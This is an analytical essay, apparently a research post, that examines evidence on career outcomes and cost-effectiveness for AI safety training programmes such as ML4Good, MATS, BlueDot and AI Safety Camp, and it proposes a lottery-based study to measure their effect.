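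Even an accurate share would partly reflect recruitment, because the most selective programmes choose people who would probably have done well anyway. An alumnus of the first AI Safety Camp recalled that it accepted about 80% of applicants, compared with roughly 3% for MATS in 2023. Comparing their alumni without allowing for this would attribute the effects of MATS's selection to its training.

MATS (2026) analysed a survey with 123 respondents and warned that people who felt positive about the programme were more likely to reply. In one cohort, 90% of respondents count as working at an AI safety organisation and 80% as working at a leading AI company. These categories must overlap, so the figures don't show how many people took each kind of job.

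### ML4Good's employers and CeSIA's 30 careers

ML4Good (2026) told applicants for its summer bootcamps that alumni had gone on to roles at the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. Its advert for the spring round listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, instead of the Future of Life Institute.

These lists show that some alumni reached good organisations, but not what share did. Six alumni, or 1.5% of about 400 participants, would be enough to fill the summer list. If each organisation on it had taken ten, the share would be 15%. It is also unclear whether the alumni at MATS were staff or fellows, who are still in training.

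Calculating a placement rate requires the number of alumni in AI safety jobs, the number who attended, and the time since they finished. ML4Good may already have much of this data from its post-bootcamp surveys, which Carolina Oliveira told Gáspár were important for measuring impact, but it does not appear to have published the results.

In a 2024 funding appeal, CeSIA said its founders' work in France had reached more than 1,000 students and steered more than 30 people towards AI safety careers. That is about 3%, but the appeal gives neither a method nor the number of those 30 who had jobs.

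The figure had also barely changed in a year. In June 2023, Dana and colleagues reported that they had reached 700 students and that 30 of them were already orienting their careers towards AI safety research or field-building. Either very few of the next 300 students did the same, or CeSIA reused the old figure and added "more than". The second seems more likely, since ML4Good was expanding at the time.

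The 3% is also a poor guide to any one activity, because about 250 of the first 700 students had only gone to a talk, while 36 had spent ten days at a bootcamp. Dana and colleagues advised other organisers to concentrate on a very small number of people, whom they could recognise in advance as exceptionally bright or motivated. That is sensible advice for running a bootcamp, but it makes the bootcamp's effect harder to prove, because such people are the most likely to enter the field without help.

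### One course, three results

BlueDot reports that its 2022 alignment course received 450 applications, offered places to 342 people and cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. Staff used the application forms to work out who was already in the field. They then searched for alumni online and sent them a survey in January 2024.

| Measure | People | Share of 342 | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
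| Working almost full-time on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36% | About £1,200 |
| Leaving out the 18 who already did so in 2022 | 105 | 31% | About £1,400 |
| Leaving out people who already planned such a career | 20 | 6% | About £7,500 |

BlueDot thought most of the last 20 would not have been in the field without the course, so the cost per new person is somewhat higher. If that was true of 15 of them, the cost would be about £10,000 each. BlueDot also believed the course had helped the other 85 find useful work sooner, but it did not say how much sooner.

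The field grew quickly over the same period, from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Many of the 105 would therefore have found jobs more easily in 2024 even without a course. Some of the 20 may have become interested because of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. But some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without the course, so 20 could be too low.

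BlueDot also had only patchy records of who attended in 2022. The 342 are people it offered a place, and some of the 123 may have attended few sessions. It does not appear to have published what happened to the 108 applicants it did not offer a place, who would be a useful but imperfect comparison group.

Courses do less well in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, in which 329 people named their four biggest career influences. Asya reports in *The Case for AI Safety Capacity-Building Work* that university groups came up 82 times, MATS six times and the online version of BlueDot's course five times. None of the continental programmes is on the published list, although ML4Good and Talos were only about a year old at the time. Asya works for the team that funds many of these programmes, so the survey had no obvious bias against them, but a course can help someone without being among their top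 four influences.

### How many stay on the continent

AI Safety Camp's organisers have come closest to an answer with their published list of at least 47 positions that participants had taken at 24 organisations, which Arb's assessment reproduces. The table groups these by where each organisation was mainly based.

| Base | Positions | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| London | 14 | Apollo Research, DeepMind, Conjecture, Center on Long-Term Risk, BlueDot |
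| Oxford | 10 | Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI, Aligned AI |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Redwood Research, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Continental Europe | 3 | Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands |
| Elsewhere, remote or unclear | 13 | EleutherAI, AI Safety Support and seven others |

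Of the 47 positions on the list, 31 were in London, Oxford or the Bay Area and three were clearly on the continent. The list counts positions rather than people, includes seven internships, and leaves out anyone who went on to a university post in Zurich or Paris. The online camps also recruited from all over the world. Even with these caveats, the gap is large. All three positions on the continent were held by founders, so participants who found work there had mostly created it themselves.

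People who go into policy seem more likely to stay in Europe. At least nine of Talos's 13 placement hosts have their main or European office in Brussels, Paris, Berlin or Geneva, and one, the Ada Lovelace Institute, is in London. Talos alumni have also gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, but Talos does not say how many.

Public pages name nine alumni of these two programmes whose later work is easy to find. Arb names five from AI Safety Camp:

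- Gavin Leech was doing a PhD in Bristol.
- Lucius Bushnaq was at Apollo Research in London.
- Fabien Roger was at Redwood Research in Berkeley.
- Rai Pokorny had joined OpenAI in San Francisco.
- Alex Mallen was at EleutherAI, a research group that works mostly online.

Marcel Mir, also from the camp, was moving to Brussels for a policy job. The Centre for Future Generations named the three Talos fellows it hosted there.

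So all the policy people were in or heading for Brussels, and none of the researchers was on the continent. But the sample is only nine people, and Arb picked its five partly because they had done well. The three Talos fellows were on temporary placements. Second records of the same person are rare, although CeSIA listed Roger as an adviser in late 2024, when he was already at Anthropic. It is unclear where most of the nine lived before their programmes, and ML4Good and AI Safety Collab don't appear to publish alumni's names alongside their jobs.

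People also come back. Alexandre Variengien interned at Redwood and wrote his master's thesis at Conjecture in London before he co-founded CeSIA. A single check of where alumni work could easily have recorded him as working in a hub and lost to France.

### How many move to London or the Bay Area

Some go directly, as the camp's 14 positions in London and seven in the Bay Area show, and others go through a second programme. Counting moves in either direction, Clay found nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, seven between Talos and GovAI, and four each between Talos and MATS and between Pivotal and GovAI. One respondent to the MATS survey was working on an AI Safety Camp project after finishing MATS.

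Clay also found that 12 of the 62 Talos alumni, 10 of the 67 from Pivotal and 3 of the 31 from PIBBSS did another fellowship afterwards. The real numbers are likely to be higher, because people tend to leave less competitive programmes off LinkedIn. Anyone who gets into MATS will probably spend at least a few months in a hub.

ARENA is an obvious next step for someone who finishes an ML4Good bootcamp in France and wants more technical training. Its autumn 2025 course brought 27 people to London for five weeks. Events on the continent can also lead people to a hub. Wache found that the Berlin retreat prompted several participants to apply to MATS.

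People who spend a few months in a hub do not always stay. Some MATS alumni went back to their universities, and others founded PRISM Eval, a company in Paris that tests AI models. But the contacts people make during a temporary stay can lead to a career in the hub. Another participant told MATS that the programme had led to membership of the London Initiative for Safe AI's office, and through it to many other contacts.

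These figures are too incomplete to show what percentage of alumni move. The quickest way to find out would be to add a country column to Clay's data, which Clay shares with researchers on request. Someone could check the 160 Talos, Pivotal and PIBBSS profiles by hand in a few days, since LinkedIn usually shows where people live.

### Counting the same researcher several times

One reader of Arb's assessment had left a job and spent four months on an AI Safety Camp project while taking BlueDot's alignment course. They then did two rounds of MATS and had been an independent researcher for about a year. All three programmes could reasonably report this person as a success, and a funder who added up their reports would count one researcher three times.

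Clay found that 139 of the 647 people (21%) had done at least one other fellowship, not counting most introductory courses. Clay's 80% figure would put about 520 of the 647 in AI safety jobs, and BlueDot reports nearly 1,000 among its own alumni. Together that would be around 1,500 people, well above the size of the whole field in 2025, so the two groups probably overlap.

Even perfect measurements of each programme's counterfactual effect would not necessarily add up to the number of researchers the programmes produce together. Suppose a biologist becomes a researcher after taking an introductory course and then a fellowship, and would have dropped out if she had missed either one. Each programme's counterfactual effect is one researcher, which adds up to two, but there is only one biologist. If either programme alone would have been enough, each has an effect of zero, because she would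 have become a researcher without it, although the two together produced one.

Each figure correctly shows what would happen if a funder cut only that programme. To find out what all the programmes achieved together, a funder has to count each person once and compare the total with the number there would have been without any programmes. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, would give the course and the fellowship half a researcher each in both cases. These shares add up correctly, but nobody can calculate them without knowing which programmes each person needed.

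### An illustrative cost per new researcher

Nobody has measured what share of ML4Good participants become researchers because of the bootcamp, so this calculation is an illustration. A place costs about €1,500 on average. If the share were 5–10%, as Arb estimated for AI Safety Camp, the cost per new researcher would be €15,000 to €30,000.

Other rates give very different results. BlueDot's 6% would give €25,000. The 2023 estimate of 7.4 full-time equivalents from 36 participants would give about €7,300, but it covered only the next few months and included work other than research.

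Arb's rate may not apply to a bootcamp. AI Safety Camp participants spent about three months on a research project, whereas ML4Good's spend eight days, mostly in lessons. Arb looked for academic publications, which many of ML4Good's governance participants will never write. The 101 people it tracked did the camp between 2020 and 2022, when there were fewer other ways into the field. ML4Good now asks applicants to have taken a first step already, which probably lowers its counterfactual effect, but it accepts only one applicant in seven and runs in person, which could raise it. Arb was reluctant to apply its results even to AI Safety Camp's earlier, in-person editions, which resemble the editions it studied more than ML4Good does.

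The €15,000 to €30,000 also leaves out what other programmes spend on the same people. A participant who goes on to MATS gets a stipend ($4,800 a month in 2023), a mentor and usually housing. Two months' stipend costs more than five places at an average bootcamp. If the person needed both programmes to become a researcher, the bootcamp accounts for only a small part of the total cost.

### A study that would settle the question

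ML4Good could run the most informative study, because it interviews about twice as many people as it accepts. At each bootcamp, it could give ten places to the strongest candidates and draw lots among the next 20 for the remaining ten. Over 12 bootcamps, 120 people would win a place by lot and 120 would lose. The two groups would be alike on average, so any difference between their later careers would be due to the bootcamp or to chance.

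If 20% of one group and 10% of the other went on to work in AI safety, a study with about 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ML4Good would need 20 months to recruit them and another two years to see where they ended up. Detecting a difference between 20% and 18% would take about 6,000 people in each group.

Staff choose between these candidates after a 15-minute interview, so some of their decisions must already be close to chance. This makes the lottery less unfair to the losers than it might seem. Losers who reapply would be a bigger problem. ML4Good could let them try again and analyse everyone by their first draw, which would keep the comparison fair but make the measured effect somewhat smaller.

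Applicants would agree to follow-up when they applied, and say where they lived, which programmes they had already done and what they planned to do if rejected. One and two years later, the researchers would ask each applicant about their employer, country, weekly hours on AI safety and any further programmes. The researchers could check public profiles for people who didn't reply, as BlueDot and Clay did. Someone who doesn't know which applicants won places should decide which jobs count, and the definition should be published before the first results come in.

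Programmes that don't want to use a lottery could follow up the applicants they narrowly rejected. Talos could do this, and so could MATS, because it keeps ranked lists of applicants for each mentor. The evidence would be weaker than from a lottery, because the people accepted were slightly stronger to begin with. If several programmes asked the same questions and shared a list of participants, they could count each researcher once.

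The results would replace the guesses in the cost calculation. If 20% of the lottery's winners and 10% of its losers worked in AI safety after two years, ML4Good would have spent €15,000 for each additional person in the field. If 18% of the losers did, it would have spent €75,000.
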